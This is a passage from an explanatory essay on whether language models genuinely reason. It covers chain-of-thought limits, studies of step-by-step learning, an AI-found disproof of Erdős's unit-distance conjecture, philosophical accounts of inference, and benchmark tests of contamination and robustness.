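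*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines what a trained model can do without its chain of thought, whatever the training method. It defines the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth procedure can reach on it. It then proves that a model's accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling when its chain is replaced with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content, such as filler. No amount of reward training can raise accuracy above the ceiling in this case, because training can change what a model writes but cannot add layers when the model answers.

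Their test case is a list of rearrangements of five objects, with 60 possible results. Small transformers that had learned to write the running result solved lists of every length tested, but did no better than guessing when the researchers erased it. Larger open reasoning models lost between 52 and 82 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems when they had to answer without their chains of thought. Nobody knows the highest score possible on those sets without chains, so it is unclear how much of the loss was unavoidable, but the drop does show that the chains contributed something. Shuffling the sentences in the chains did not lower scores, while shuffling the individual tokens lowered them as much as erasing the chains.

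This theory fits Wei and colleagues' finding that a row of dots helped no more than answering directly. It is also compatible with one of Kambhampati's points, since the proofs don't require a chain to be readable or to describe accurately what the network did. But the proofs count against the idea that written steps only remind the model of an answer. On a task like the five-object one, no fixed-depth process can recall the answer, with or without a reminder, and the intermediate results have to get into the text somehow.

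### When steps are easier to learn than shortcuts

A transformer that can follow a procedure might still learn something else. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (October 2026), Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari offer an explanation of when training produces the procedure. Despite the title, they treat the two as ends of a spectrum. They explain the outcome by how much of the preceding text the next token depends on.

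In the cup game, for example, three starting positions and three possible swaps each time give 177,147 different games of ten swaps. If the training text gives only the swaps and the final position, the model has to find some pattern that covers all of these games. If the text also gives the position after every swap, each new position depends on the previous position and the current swap, and the nine combinations of these cover games of any length.

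Nadgir and colleagues make this precise with a de Bruijn graph. Suppose that the last $c$ tokens are enough to determine which tokens may come next. Each possible run of $c$ tokens is a node in the graph, each permitted next token is an edge to another node, and a piece of reasoning is a path from a starting node to an answer. Call a path covered if every one of its edges appears somewhere in the training examples. For paths drawn at random, the expected number of examples needed to cover all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of them is

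$$P_\epsilon \leq \frac{|E|}{\epsilon}$$

where $|E|$ is the number of edges. Covering 95% of the paths therefore takes at most 20 examples per edge, and they prove that in suitable graphs the edges are vanishingly few compared with the paths. Short examples can also contain every edge of much longer problems. When they trained transformers on artificial data of this kind, the number of examples needed did grow in proportion to the number of edges. Some models reproduced over 95% of the paths after training on about one path in a hundred billion.

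However, the structure has to be visible in the text. In another experiment, the researchers relabelled the tokens according to their position, which hid the underlying graph without changing it. A learner that recovered the graph would have needed no more examples than before, but the transformers needed more, roughly as many as one would predict from the relabelled text. This counts against Sutskever's idea that compressing data well means extracting its secrets, at least for models and amounts of data of this size.

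Nadgir and colleagues then fine-tuned a small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on equations such as $-4(2x+13)+10=-122$. One version learned from examples that listed only the operations leading to the answer, such as subtracting 10 from both sides and then dividing by −4. Another learned from examples that also wrote out the new equation after each operation. A third learned to give the answer directly. The version that wrote the equations was right 97.3% of the time. Although its text looked like a worked solution, the version that listed only the operations was right 58.7% of the time, hardly better than the 56.4% for answering directly. It listed wrong operations in 16.6% of its correct answers, while the version that wrote the equations never reached a correct answer through wrong steps.

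Extra length does not explain the difference. In a second task, the model read a story with 20 actions and answered questions about where characters believed an object was. It reached 86.6% accuracy with examples that restated each action and then recorded the full situation, but 43.8% with examples of similar length that restated each action and described only what it changed.

In the most telling test, the researchers put an equation from a different problem into the middle of the model's working. The version that wrote an equation after every step tended to ignore what came before and solve the new equation. That is bad for getting the original answer, but it is what one would expect if each line came from the line above. Inserting random operations also hurt this version more. With insertions at 30% of the steps, it got 190 answers right, compared with 428 for the version that listed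 only operations. So when damage to a model's working doesn't change its answer, the reason may be that the working did not produce the answer. This could also explain Kambhampati's observation that wrong steps did no harm in one formal task. If so, the observation would apply to models trained in that way, not to all models.

The small model's accuracy on equations held steady only up to 12 operations, the most in any of its training examples, and then fell. Because the drop began at that point, it looks more like a limit of the training than the kind of slips that a person who understands how to rearrange an equation may also make more often in a long problem.

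Whether ordinary reasoning models work like this is harder to establish because their chains seldom record the whole situation. Nadgir and colleagues gave two Qwen3 models access to only the question and their most recent tokens. With about a tenth of the usual text available, both kept roughly 90% of their accuracy on school arithmetic problems and 80% on harder mathematics. On graduate-level science questions, the larger model kept 80% and the smaller one 65%. When the smaller model instead had access to an equal number of randomly chosen earlier tokens, its accuracy on the mathematics fell almost to zero. The models can evidently continue from a short stretch of recent work. Reasoning in steps requires this ability, but a model making a chain of local guesses would have it too.

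### A new proof as evidence

The strongest results in mathematics seem to avoid these complications, because a proof is either valid or not. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give $n-1$ pairs and a simple square grid gives about $2n$. A suitably scaled grid gives $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$, where $C$ is a constant, so the exponent falls towards 1 as $n$ grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for infinitely many $n$, where $\delta$ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

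In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues checked and simplified the proof, and each of the nine mathematicians added comments. Erdős's grid consists of the numbers $a+bi$ with whole $a$ and $b$, and the model replaced these with richer number systems. The natural way to do that is to choose one system and take points from larger and larger regions of it. Sawin explains that this would have discouraged a human researcher, because every choice of system gives Erdős's own bound, so nothing suggests that the choice matters. The model instead kept the size of the region fixed and used an infinite sequence of larger and larger systems. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and considered this approach, but found it a "very scary" route that often fails.

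OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics or given software to search through proof strategies. The company tried it on a collection of Erdős's problems. According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics in one go, and people then improved the presentation with Codex, another OpenAI model. OpenAI also published what it calls an abridged version of the chain of thought. Quanta Magazine reports that this was a rewritten summary that two human experts produced using Codex, and Smithsonian magazine notes that OpenAI did not release the original output.

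Quanta Magazine asked OpenAI's Bubeck whether a tool such as Lean had verified the model's results as it worked. He treated the question as irrelevant because humans don't use Lean when they reason, and added that anyone could look at the chain of thought.

Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians, found that most of the chain consists of attempts to build a counterexample rather than prove the conjecture. He also found that it moves quickly through ideas from many areas until it reaches the decisive one, which it then develops methodically. This resembles how a mathematician might work, and so gives some support to Bubeck's view that the model reasons as a human would. But a summary edited by experts is weaker evidence about the order and manner of the work than the original would be, and Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, points out that each step of the chain may depend on a good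 deal of further computation.

Kambhampati can accept that no proof checker took part, because in his account rewards for checkable steps had already taught the model during training to combine plausible ones. OpenAI says it did not train the model specifically for mathematics, but it keeps the details secret, and a general-purpose model may still have received many of its rewards for work on mathematical problems.

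The content of the proof lends some support to Kambhampati's description. Its main ingredients were already in the literature, some for decades. A 2026 column for the Mathematical Association of America says the model succeeded because it seriously pursued the possibility that Erdős was wrong and kept applying known approaches until one worked. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, commenting in Scientific American on another AI proof, expects more cases in which a supposedly hard problem turns out to have an easy solution. He says most of the prompt for that proof was there to make the model put in enough effort.

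Gowers suggests a way to measure how much of such a success could be explained by persistence. His measure uses the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. If the hints amount to $k$ bits of information and the expert then needs time $t$, the difficulty is roughly $2^k + t$, because someone without the hints could try all $2^k$ possibilities. Ten bits mean about a thousand attempts, and forty bits about a trillion. His hints for the unit distance problem begin with "look for a counterexample" and "take the best known construction and generalize it", followed by Sawin's suggestion to use number systems of increasing size. He guesses that the full list would be fairly short, and shorter than for the best human work on a related problem.

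But the formula has a second term. Trying a thousand hints only helps someone who can follow up each one and recognise which is working, so the stitching account needs more detail here. Suppose a proof has 50 steps that must all be right. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, about one attempt in 200 succeeds. If it gets each step right half the time, about one in a thousand trillion succeeds. Melanie Matchett Wood, also one of the nine, rightly warns that a published success leaves out all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Those failures matter a great deal for judging how reliable the models are, but they cannot explain how a system with no ability to pick valid steps could find a long correct proof.

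A new proof therefore makes blind recombination very unlikely, but it does not show how the model chose its steps. The model might have applied general rules, like one that has learned all nine transitions in the cup game, or it might have chosen each step because it resembled steps that followed similar lines elsewhere. It would help to change one line of the working and see whether the later lines follow the change, as Nadgir and colleagues did with equations. Outsiders cannot do this when the model is internal and they have only a rewritten summary of its working.

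The two accounts also lead to different expectations outside mathematics. OpenAI argues that a model that can keep a long argument coherent will be useful in biology, engineering and medicine. If Kambhampati is right, the ability should weaken where developers have no good way of checking the steps. Experts could check the unit distance proof line by line, but nobody can check the advice about the brother and the stranger that way. Success in number theory is therefore weak evidence about how a model arrives at that advice.

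## The view that the answer depends on what counts as reasoning

Two people could agree about every step of a model's computation and still disagree about whether it reasons, because they mean different things by the word. Millière and Buckner suspect that much of the dispute is verbal in this way. Philosophers' definitions of reasoning range from very strict to very lenient, and a simple logic problem shows how they differ. Suppose a user gives a model two premises:

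1. It rained last night.
2. If it rained last night, then the streets are wet.

The model replies that the streets are wet. This answer follows by modus ponens, the rule that "q" can be concluded from "p" and "if p, then q". Everyone accepts that the answer is correct, but the definitions differ over how the model must reach it for the process to count as reasoning.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

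The rain problem comes from *What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012), in which a person wakes up, remembers the rain, concludes that the streets are wet and chooses shoes accordingly. Boghossian argues that this is an inference only if the thoughts about rain do more than cause the thought about the streets. A depressed man's thought "I am having so much fun" may regularly cause him to think "Yet there is so much suffering in the world", but he does not infer the second thought from the first. Boghossian calls the missing requirement the Taking Condition. The thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion, and draw the conclusion for that reason. This has to be something the person does and can become aware of doing, rather than an automatic process in some part of the person's mind.

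The condition explains why some inferences seem impossible. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic, but an ordinary person who lacks the proof cannot infer it directly from them, because that person cannot see that the axioms support it.

Boghossian also holds that inference is reasoning with beliefs. If language models have no beliefs, they infer nothing about the streets, however reliably they give the right answer. Whether they have beliefs is controversial. Millière and Buckner describe work by Levinstein and Herrmann, who tested methods for reading from a model's activations whether it treats a statement as true. Classifiers that learned to do this for one set of statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements.

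Boghossian quotes a related requirement from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that a robot cannot reason unless it can ask itself whether two propositions are consistent and let the answer guide what it believes. A reasoning model can write "does this follow?" and then change its answer, but this meets Pettit's requirement only if the model has attitudes to propositions, such as beliefs.

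A user could also ask the model why it thinks the streets are wet, and it would probably cite the two premises. Boghossian considers a similar proposal about people, that believing something for a reason partly consists in being disposed to cite that reason when asked. He rejects it because a reason has to have had its effect when the person formed the belief. What people say afterwards may be very good evidence of their reasons, but it cannot make something their reason. A model's later explanation is likewise evidence at best, and how good it is depends on whether such explanations are faithful to how the model reached its answer.

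The main weakness of the Taking Condition is that nobody has explained what taking is, even in people. It could be a belief that the premises support the conclusion, but a child playing hide-and-seek can reason "he wouldn't have left his bicycle by that tree, so he must be behind the hedge" without having any beliefs about premises and conclusions. It could also be following a rule such as modus ponens, but to follow a rule, a person has to infer what it requires in the present case, and that inference would need another rule, and so on without end. Boghossian responds by treating rule-following as impossible to analyse further.

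Other philosophers would drop or weaken the condition. Wright (2012) concludes that philosophers should drop it, and Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that it cannot plausibly explain all the knowledge people gain by inference. Shea (2024), in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, proposes that the sense that a conclusion follows is a kind of feeling rather than a belief. Without an analysis of taking, researchers have nothing definite to look for inside a language model.

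### Rules that need no awareness

In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum start from psychology and ask how inference differs from association. They define a bare inferential transition as a step between two mental representations whose parts are arranged like the words of a sentence. The step must happen because the representations' structure fits a logical rule built into the system, with no other intervening cause. In the rain problem, a mind makes such a transition if it moves to "the streets are wet" because its premises have the forms "p" and "if p, then q". The mind need not be aware of the rule or represent it.

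Unlike inferences, associations don't respond to evidence. A psychology experiment might lead a person to associate the thought that Donald Trump is president with the thought that the sun will one day explode. Good evidence that the two are unrelated would not break the link; only repeated exposure to one without the other would. By contrast, someone who learns that bananas are really red, and that every yellow one was part of a prank, will stop inferring that a thing is yellow because it is a banana.

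Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also exclude a system that moves from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" as a fixed routine. That system follows a rule about rain and streets, whereas a logical rule applies whatever the premises are about.

They cite an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues as evidence that people make such transitions without noticing. Participants saw a sentence of the form "if p, then q" for two and a half seconds, and then "p" for a twentieth of a second, too briefly to see consciously. This made "q" easier to process, but flashing "q" did not make "p" easier. A simple association between the two halves of the sentence should have worked in both directions, but the effect appeared only in the direction where the inference is valid.

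Researchers can look for this kind of reasoning in a language model. Transformers trained on formal tasks can learn procedures that ignore what their inputs are about, as a later section describes. But Millière and Buckner leave open whether a model's vectors have the required sentence-like structure, and whether a learned procedure is as robust as a built-in rule. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's test for a built-in rule is how the system would behave if nothing interfered, so a rule learned in training seems to qualify. A system could also have a rule by this test and often fail to act on it. An answer to a rain problem, right or wrong, would therefore not prove whether a model has modus ponens.

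Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can also account for part of what Boghossian wanted. They imagine a logician who thinks that modus ponens is invalid but whose mind still makes the transition automatically. Unlike other people, the logician would not be disposed to think "it rained, therefore the streets are wet". They call transitions that a person is disposed to endorse with such a thought rich inferential transitions, and these do not have to be conscious either. On this account, when a model writes "therefore", the word matters only if it expresses such a disposition.

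In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (2021), the philosopher Nicholas Shea draws a broader distinction, which requires neither sentence-like representations nor rules of logic. He describes a basic network as a large collection of separate dispositions, each of which produces a particular output for a particular range of inputs. How the network should treat pictures of trains, for example, has almost no bearing on how it should treat pictures of cherries. Shea calls this content-specific computation. A content-general computation (Shea's term is "non-content-specific") applies the same procedure to all its inputs, whatever they are about.

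A model could solve the rain problem in either way. It might give "wet" a high score because texts often mention rain and wet streets together, just as it completes "Curiosity killed the" with "cat". Or it might repeat whatever follows "then" in the second premise. One could distinguish the two by changing that premise to "If it rained last night, then the streets are purple". The learned link between rain and wetness still favours "wet", while the general procedure gives "purple". Boghossian uses a similar example to argue that people have a general rule. Someone who doesn't know what a Malament–Hogarth space-time is can still learn that such space-times have no Cauchy surface, hear that x is one of them, and conclude that x has no Cauchy surface.

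Shea applies the distinction between content-specific and content-general computation to the patterns of activation that represent things, not to the arithmetic that implements them. Every network multiplies and adds by the same formulas whatever the text is about, but that doesn't make it content-general in Shea's sense. Basic networks are mostly content-specific, and adding an explicit memory store is one way to give them content-general computation as well. Shea thinks human thought combines the two, with concepts taking part in both. If so, the question about a language model is which kind of computation it uses for which tasks, and a single verdict on whether it reasons could be misleading.

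### Animals, maps and ordinary descriptions

Many animals solve new problems without language, so Buckner has proposed a minimum standard for inference that doesn't require sentences or logic. As Millière and Buckner describe it, an animal can make a practical inference by judging how similar a situation is to others it knows, using something like a mental map or model. Its rules of thumb only have to work well in its environment. By this standard, a system could count as reasoning if it compared the description with a general model of what rain does to streets and concluded that the streets are wet. Its conclusion about wet streets could still count as reasoning even if it got a problem about purple streets wrong.

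A language model would meet this standard if its internal steps followed procedures that generalise and respond to the structure of a situation, and would fail if it only reproduced memorised pairs of inputs and outputs. Current models are more likely to satisfy this definition than the others, because they answer many questions that nobody has asked before. But a new question can be very close to an old one, so answering a newly worded question doesn't show that a model meets even this minimal standard.

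*Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025) proposes a similarly lenient definition, in which an inference is a transition between representations that one can evaluate as rational or irrational, in the context of information that matters to an organism. This definition could cover animals, parts of a human mind and potentially some artificial systems. A language model's advice about the rain is easy to evaluate as rational, but it is less clear what information matters to a system that doesn't have to find food or stay alive.

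According to Millière and Buckner, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start from how people ordinarily describe chatbots rather than from a definition. Users say, and mean literally, that a model answered a question. People are normally reliable at recognising when someone has answered a question, so Cappelen and Dever think that such descriptions have strong initial justification. Answering also makes sense only together with other mental states, such as believing that the answer is true and intending to give it. They conclude that anyone with good reason to say that the model answered the question about the streets also has good reason to say that it has beliefs and intentions.

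This argument does not require evidence from inside the model, but it attributes to the model the same states that strict definitions of reasoning require. If it succeeds, it removes one reason for thinking that models fail Boghossian's test.

The argument relies heavily on people's ability to tell an answer from an imitation of one, and that ability developed when all speakers were human. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted privacy even to talk to ELIZA. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a longer conversation would have exposed ELIZA, and that current models are much better at sustaining a convincing conversation. But Block's lookup machine could also sustain one for its full hour. People's ordinary descriptions are therefore a reasonable starting point, but evidence about how the model works could overturn them.

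### Human errors that depend on content

People who deny that models reason often point to cases where a model solves one version of a problem but fails another with the same structure. People are inconsistent in this way too. Consider the argument "All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but does not follow, as replacing "roses" with "cats" shows. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to accept an invalid argument when they already believe its conclusion, a tendency called belief bias.

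The Wason selection task shows that content can also help. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To check the rule, one has to turn over E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. People often get this wrong. They do better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be an adult, and the cards show "beer", "cola", "25" and "16". The logic is the same, but people more easily see that they need to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink.

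Lampinen and colleagues gave language models both kinds of problem and also asked them to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Millière and Buckner report that the models were more accurate when the content pointed to the logically correct answer, and made errors similar to people's when it pointed to a wrong one. The models also tended to be less confident on problems that took people longer.

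These results undermine the argument that models do not reason because their errors depend on content, since the same argument would show that people do not reason either. But the results do not show that people have only content-specific abilities. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe a study by Handley and colleagues, who asked participants either whether a conclusion followed or whether it was believable. Some arguments were valid but had absurd conclusions, such as that a feather is heavy. This conflict made people slower and less accurate at judging believability, but hardly affected their judgements of logic. People seem to apply at least modus ponens automatically, whatever the content. If so, belief bias shows that content interferes with a logical ability people do have.

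### Chicago and the painting

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, extended the comparison from logic puzzles to everyday cause and effect, and also intervened on models' activations. They tested 142 people and 46 models on 433 short items, each with two possible answers. Some items asked for the outcome of an event and others for its cause. In one item, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali. It is still north, because turning around does not change Ali's location. Another item replaces Chicago with a painting, and the answer is the same. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that "Chicago" brings to mind a map with fixed compass directions, while "painting" brings to mind a room, where people think in terms of left and right.

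People were right on 71% of the items overall, where guessing would have given 50%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 90% and GPT-5.2 reached 87%. A smaller model, Google's gemma-4-12b, best matched people's pattern of answers, though it was right only 61% of the time. The table compares people with this model on some of the item types. The model's score is what it gave the right answer minus what it gave the wrong one, so a negative number means it tended to score the wrong answer higher.

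| Example of the item type, with the right answer | People's accuracy | Model's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ali pours water into an empty cup; the cup is wet | 92% | 15.7 |
| An empty glass is on the table and Ali fills the sink; the glass is dry | 79% | 2.7 |
| Ali faces away from Chicago and turns 180 degrees; Chicago is in front | 75% | 4.5 |
| A painting is on Ali's left and Ali turns left; the painting is in front | 67% | 1.3 |
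| Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around; Chicago is north | 64% | −2.5 |
| A painting is north of Ali and Ali turns around; the painting is north | 58% | −7.3 |

Across all item types, the correlation between people's accuracy and the model's scores was 0.89. People's accuracy differed fairly little between distant places and nearby objects, by six percentage points for compass directions. Other changes in content affected their accuracy far more. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people correctly answered that the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew when it was on the table instead.

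Carelessness does not explain these errors. In a second group of 70 people, participants who saw the same item again tended to repeat their mistake, and some defended it in writing. A result below 1% is also far worse than guessing. However, some of the errors may come from how people read the items. Someone told about stew and a stove may assume the stove was mentioned for a reason and imagine the stew being heated, which is sensible reasoning about a different situation. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the items are somewhat ambiguous, which is why they asked only which of two answers was more likely.

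They examined the models' attention heads, which move information between tokens, to find out what produced the human-like answers. They also call these heads "neurons". For each item, they wrote three variants that changed an irrelevant detail, such as "mountain" for "painting", and three that changed the relation and therefore the answer, such as "south" for "north". They then ran the model on the original item, but replaced one head's activations with those from a variant, and measured how much the model's preference between the two answers changed. A head was content-sensitive if its effect depended more on the irrelevant details, and abstraction-sensitive if it depended more on the relation.

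Next they switched off groups of heads by setting their output to zero. Switching off even a few of the most content-sensitive heads quickly weakened the match between gemma-4-12b and people. Switching off abstraction-sensitive heads weakened it less than switching off random heads. They found the same when they combined results from 15 models. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models respond like people because they match patterns, even though they also contain abstract representations.

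This is good evidence that content-sensitive heads matter for these models' answers, but there is some doubt about why. The content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers than the abstraction-sensitive ones, so switching them off may remove information that later heads use, including the heads that handle abstract relations. The randomly chosen heads are only a partial check on this, because Studdiford and Lupyan did not match them by layer.

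The conclusion about people is even weaker, because nobody intervened on a human brain. The evidence that people match patterns in the same way is that they make similar errors, but similar errors can have different causes. Models learn from human writing, so they could pick up people's expectations about stew and stoves without sharing the process that produced them. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that people can represent abstract causes, and point out that a person who makes the mistake about the painting can step back and recognise it.

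The two most accurate models also resembled people less, because they avoided many human mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan could not inspect these models' activations, but they suspect that the models still rely on pattern matching and that better training has taught them which abstractions suit a task. DeepSeek-R1 did write longer chains of thought on items that people found harder, so some similarity remains. But the study's direct evidence for pattern matching comes from weaker models, and the strongest ones may have moved towards procedures that depend less on content.

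### From definitions to reliability

Part of the dispute disappears once people state their definitions. A follower of Boghossian can deny that a model reasons about the wet streets while a follower of Buckner affirms it, and both can be right about how the model works. But no definition settles whether the model would also get the purple streets right, or whether its answer changes when a painting replaces Chicago. These are questions of fact that matter to anyone who uses a model, however they define reasoning.

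Much of the dispute is therefore about reliability. A content-specific procedure can be very reliable where the training data contained many similar cases, and Studdiford and Lupyan argue that it suits everyday problems, in which the details usually matter. It becomes risky when a familiar detail points to the wrong answer. In the case of the broken promise, the model's advice should depend on how badly the stranger needs the hospital, not on whether the brother is moving a sofa or a piano. If the advice changed with the furniture, it would be unreliable even on the most lenient definition of reasoning.

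The stricter definitions concern more than reliability, though. Boghossian argues that a fully rational person must be able to examine a conclusion that has simply come to mind and decide whether to endorse it. People who ask for moral advice may also care whether the adviser took the stranger's need as a reason, as well as whether the advice was good.

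## Do correct answers depend on having seen similar problems?

A model that applies a general procedure may do no better on familiar problems than one that recombines familiar solutions, but it should do better on unfamiliar ones. Researchers therefore test whether accuracy holds when they keep a problem's structure but change its surface details or remove whatever made it familiar.

### A famous puzzle and its variants

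A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. If the ball costs $x$, then $x + (x + 1) = 1.10$, so the ball costs 5 cents, although many people answer 10. The puzzle and its answer appear in so many books and web pages that a model could remember the 5 cents. Suppose instead that a kettle and a mug cost £37 together and the kettle costs £23 more than the mug. The equation has the same form, $x + (x + 23) = 37$, and the mug costs £7, but no well-known page gives that answer. A tester can also keep the famous wording but change the structure. If the bat costs $1, rather than $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 10 cents, and a model that answers 5 has probably responded to the wording.

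Millière and Buckner use the statistical terms interpolation, for prediction in cases that resemble many training examples, and extrapolation, for prediction where the training data offer little or no support. They describe a sophisticated sceptic who accepts that models do more than repeat stored text, but thinks that they mostly interpolate and seldom extrapolate reliably. How familiar a case is depends on which features one compares. The kettle and bat problems involve different objects but have nearly the same equations. A model that represents the equation has therefore turned an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one. Much of what people learn in algebra lessons is how to do this.

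A high score can also come from contamination, which means that the test questions, or very similar ones, were in the training data. Psychologists distinguish performance, which is getting the right output, from competence, which is the underlying ability that makes right outputs reliable. Contamination can produce performance without competence. A competent person can also get a wrong answer, as when someone who knows long division makes a mistake in a long calculation.

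Outsiders can rarely search a company's training data, so they look for indirect signs of contamination, meaning that the data included the test questions. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a school mathematics exam. People did better on the 2025 exam, but the models, versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek, did worse on it, and it had been public for less time. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) estimated contamination directly for a set of tax-law questions. Gemini 3 Pro, with about 90% contamination, judged 94.85% of cases correctly, while GPT-4.1, with about 30%, judged 85.66% correctly. But Gemini 3 Pro is also newer and may simply be better at law. When the models only had to translate each case into Prolog, a logic programming language, contamination and accuracy were only weakly related.

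### Changing the question

Testing the same model on original and altered problems avoids some of this difficulty. When researchers altered school math word problems, adding irrelevant details lowered accuracy more than changing the numbers did. GPT-3 matched human accuracy on letter-string analogies (if "abc" becomes "abd", what does "ijk" become?), but later studies found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on variations that left people's accuracy unchanged. The comparison with people matters because a variation that lowers people's accuracy too may just be harder.

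Song, Han and Goodman (2026) survey many results of this kind in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*. They distinguish plain failure at a task from robustness issues, where a model's performance seems adequate but is unstable. For example, reasoning models such as o1-mini pass many standard tests of whether they can tell what a character in a story believes, but small changes to the story still disrupt their answers. A model's answer can also change with the order of the options, an early number in the prompt, a logically equivalent rewording, or the wording of a moral question. Because the survey deliberately collects failures from many generations of models, it shows how varied they are, not how often a current model fails. Google DeepMind has since built a benchmark that, according to Levytam (2026) in *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*, tests whether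 models answer simple questions consistently across retries and slight variations.

In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025; published in *IEEE Access* in 2026) replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct option. For example, if a question asked for the capital of Australia and offered Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne and Perth, they would replace "Canberra". This change works for almost any multiple-choice question. They reasoned that a model could no longer pick the answer by its association with the question and would have to reject the other three. They applied the change to 13,346 questions from MMLU, a public benchmark covering 57 subjects, and to 950 university-entrance questions that had never been public. All 16 models lost accuracy. The table gives results for six of them on the English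 version of MMLU, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Original questions | With "None of the other answers" |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (reasoning model) | 89% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B (reasoning model) | 72% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% |
| Llama-3-70B | 78% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% |

Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that the models with the largest drops rely mostly on memory. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of 9% suggests a further cause. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the model chose the new option, "none of the others", less often than chance. As the researchers point out, this option is common in exams but seldom correct, and a model may have learned this. The study therefore measured a tendency to avoid the phrase as well as an inability to eliminate options. This tendency still counts against the model, because it outweighed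 what the model had learned about the subject.

Choosing the new option doesn't require much reasoning either. A model that had memorised "Canberra" could recall it, find it missing and choose "None of the other answers". The test is better at showing whether a model can use a memorised answer than whether it has memorised one. The researchers also had no human comparison group and did not ask ordinary models to write out steps before answering. The two reasoning models, which are trained to write out steps, had the smallest drops in accuracy on MMLU in English. DeepSeek-R1-70B kept five sixths of its accuracy, while Llama-3-70B, a model of the same size without reasoning training, kept less than two fifths. All 16 models date from early 2025 or earlier.

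The evidence of contamination in this study is mixed. Models lost an average of 57% of their accuracy on the public questions and 50% on the private ones, as would be expected if they had seen the public ones. The 2025 version also cited the effects of translation as a sign of contamination, because it said models lost more accuracy on questions in their original language. But its average losses were slightly larger in translation. For MMLU, which was written in English, they were 56.9% in English and 58.4% in Spanish. For the Spanish exam, they were 49.8% in Spanish and 50.2% in English. *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2026) describes the differences between languages as minimal in its summary of the published version.

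### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also solve a new problem by a method that would fail on the next one. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for such methods in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. The researchers gave the puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, usually as tables of digits that stood for colours. The models had to produce the new grid and state the rule behind the change. The researchers judged by hand all of o3's rules and those that Claude and Gemini gave when they could run Python code.

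Given the puzzles as digits, o3 got about 76% of the grids right, slightly more than the 73% people got with pictures. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle, the solver had to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appeared least often, sort them by their digits and return the second smallest. This gave the right answer, but the digits were arbitrary labels, so numbering the colours differently could have changed Claude's answer without changing the picture.

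These rules are stronger evidence against humanlike abstraction than against reasoning in general. Claude's rule fits every example in the puzzle, and finding such a rule takes some inference. The comparison is also uneven, because people saw colours and might have used number patterns too if they had seen digits. About 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. Beger and colleagues reply that other researchers had taken high scores on the digit version as proof of humanlike abstraction, and their results undermine that conclusion. In preliminary experiments, they also found signs that models had overfitted to the usual digit encoding in the better-known ARC benchmarks, on which companies often report scores.

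Accuracy scores alone would overestimate the models' grasp of the rules in the digit version of the puzzles and underestimate it in the picture version. With images and the ability to run Python code, o3 got only 29% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. Gemini got about 6% of the grids right and stated the intended rule for almost 24%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid in the image.

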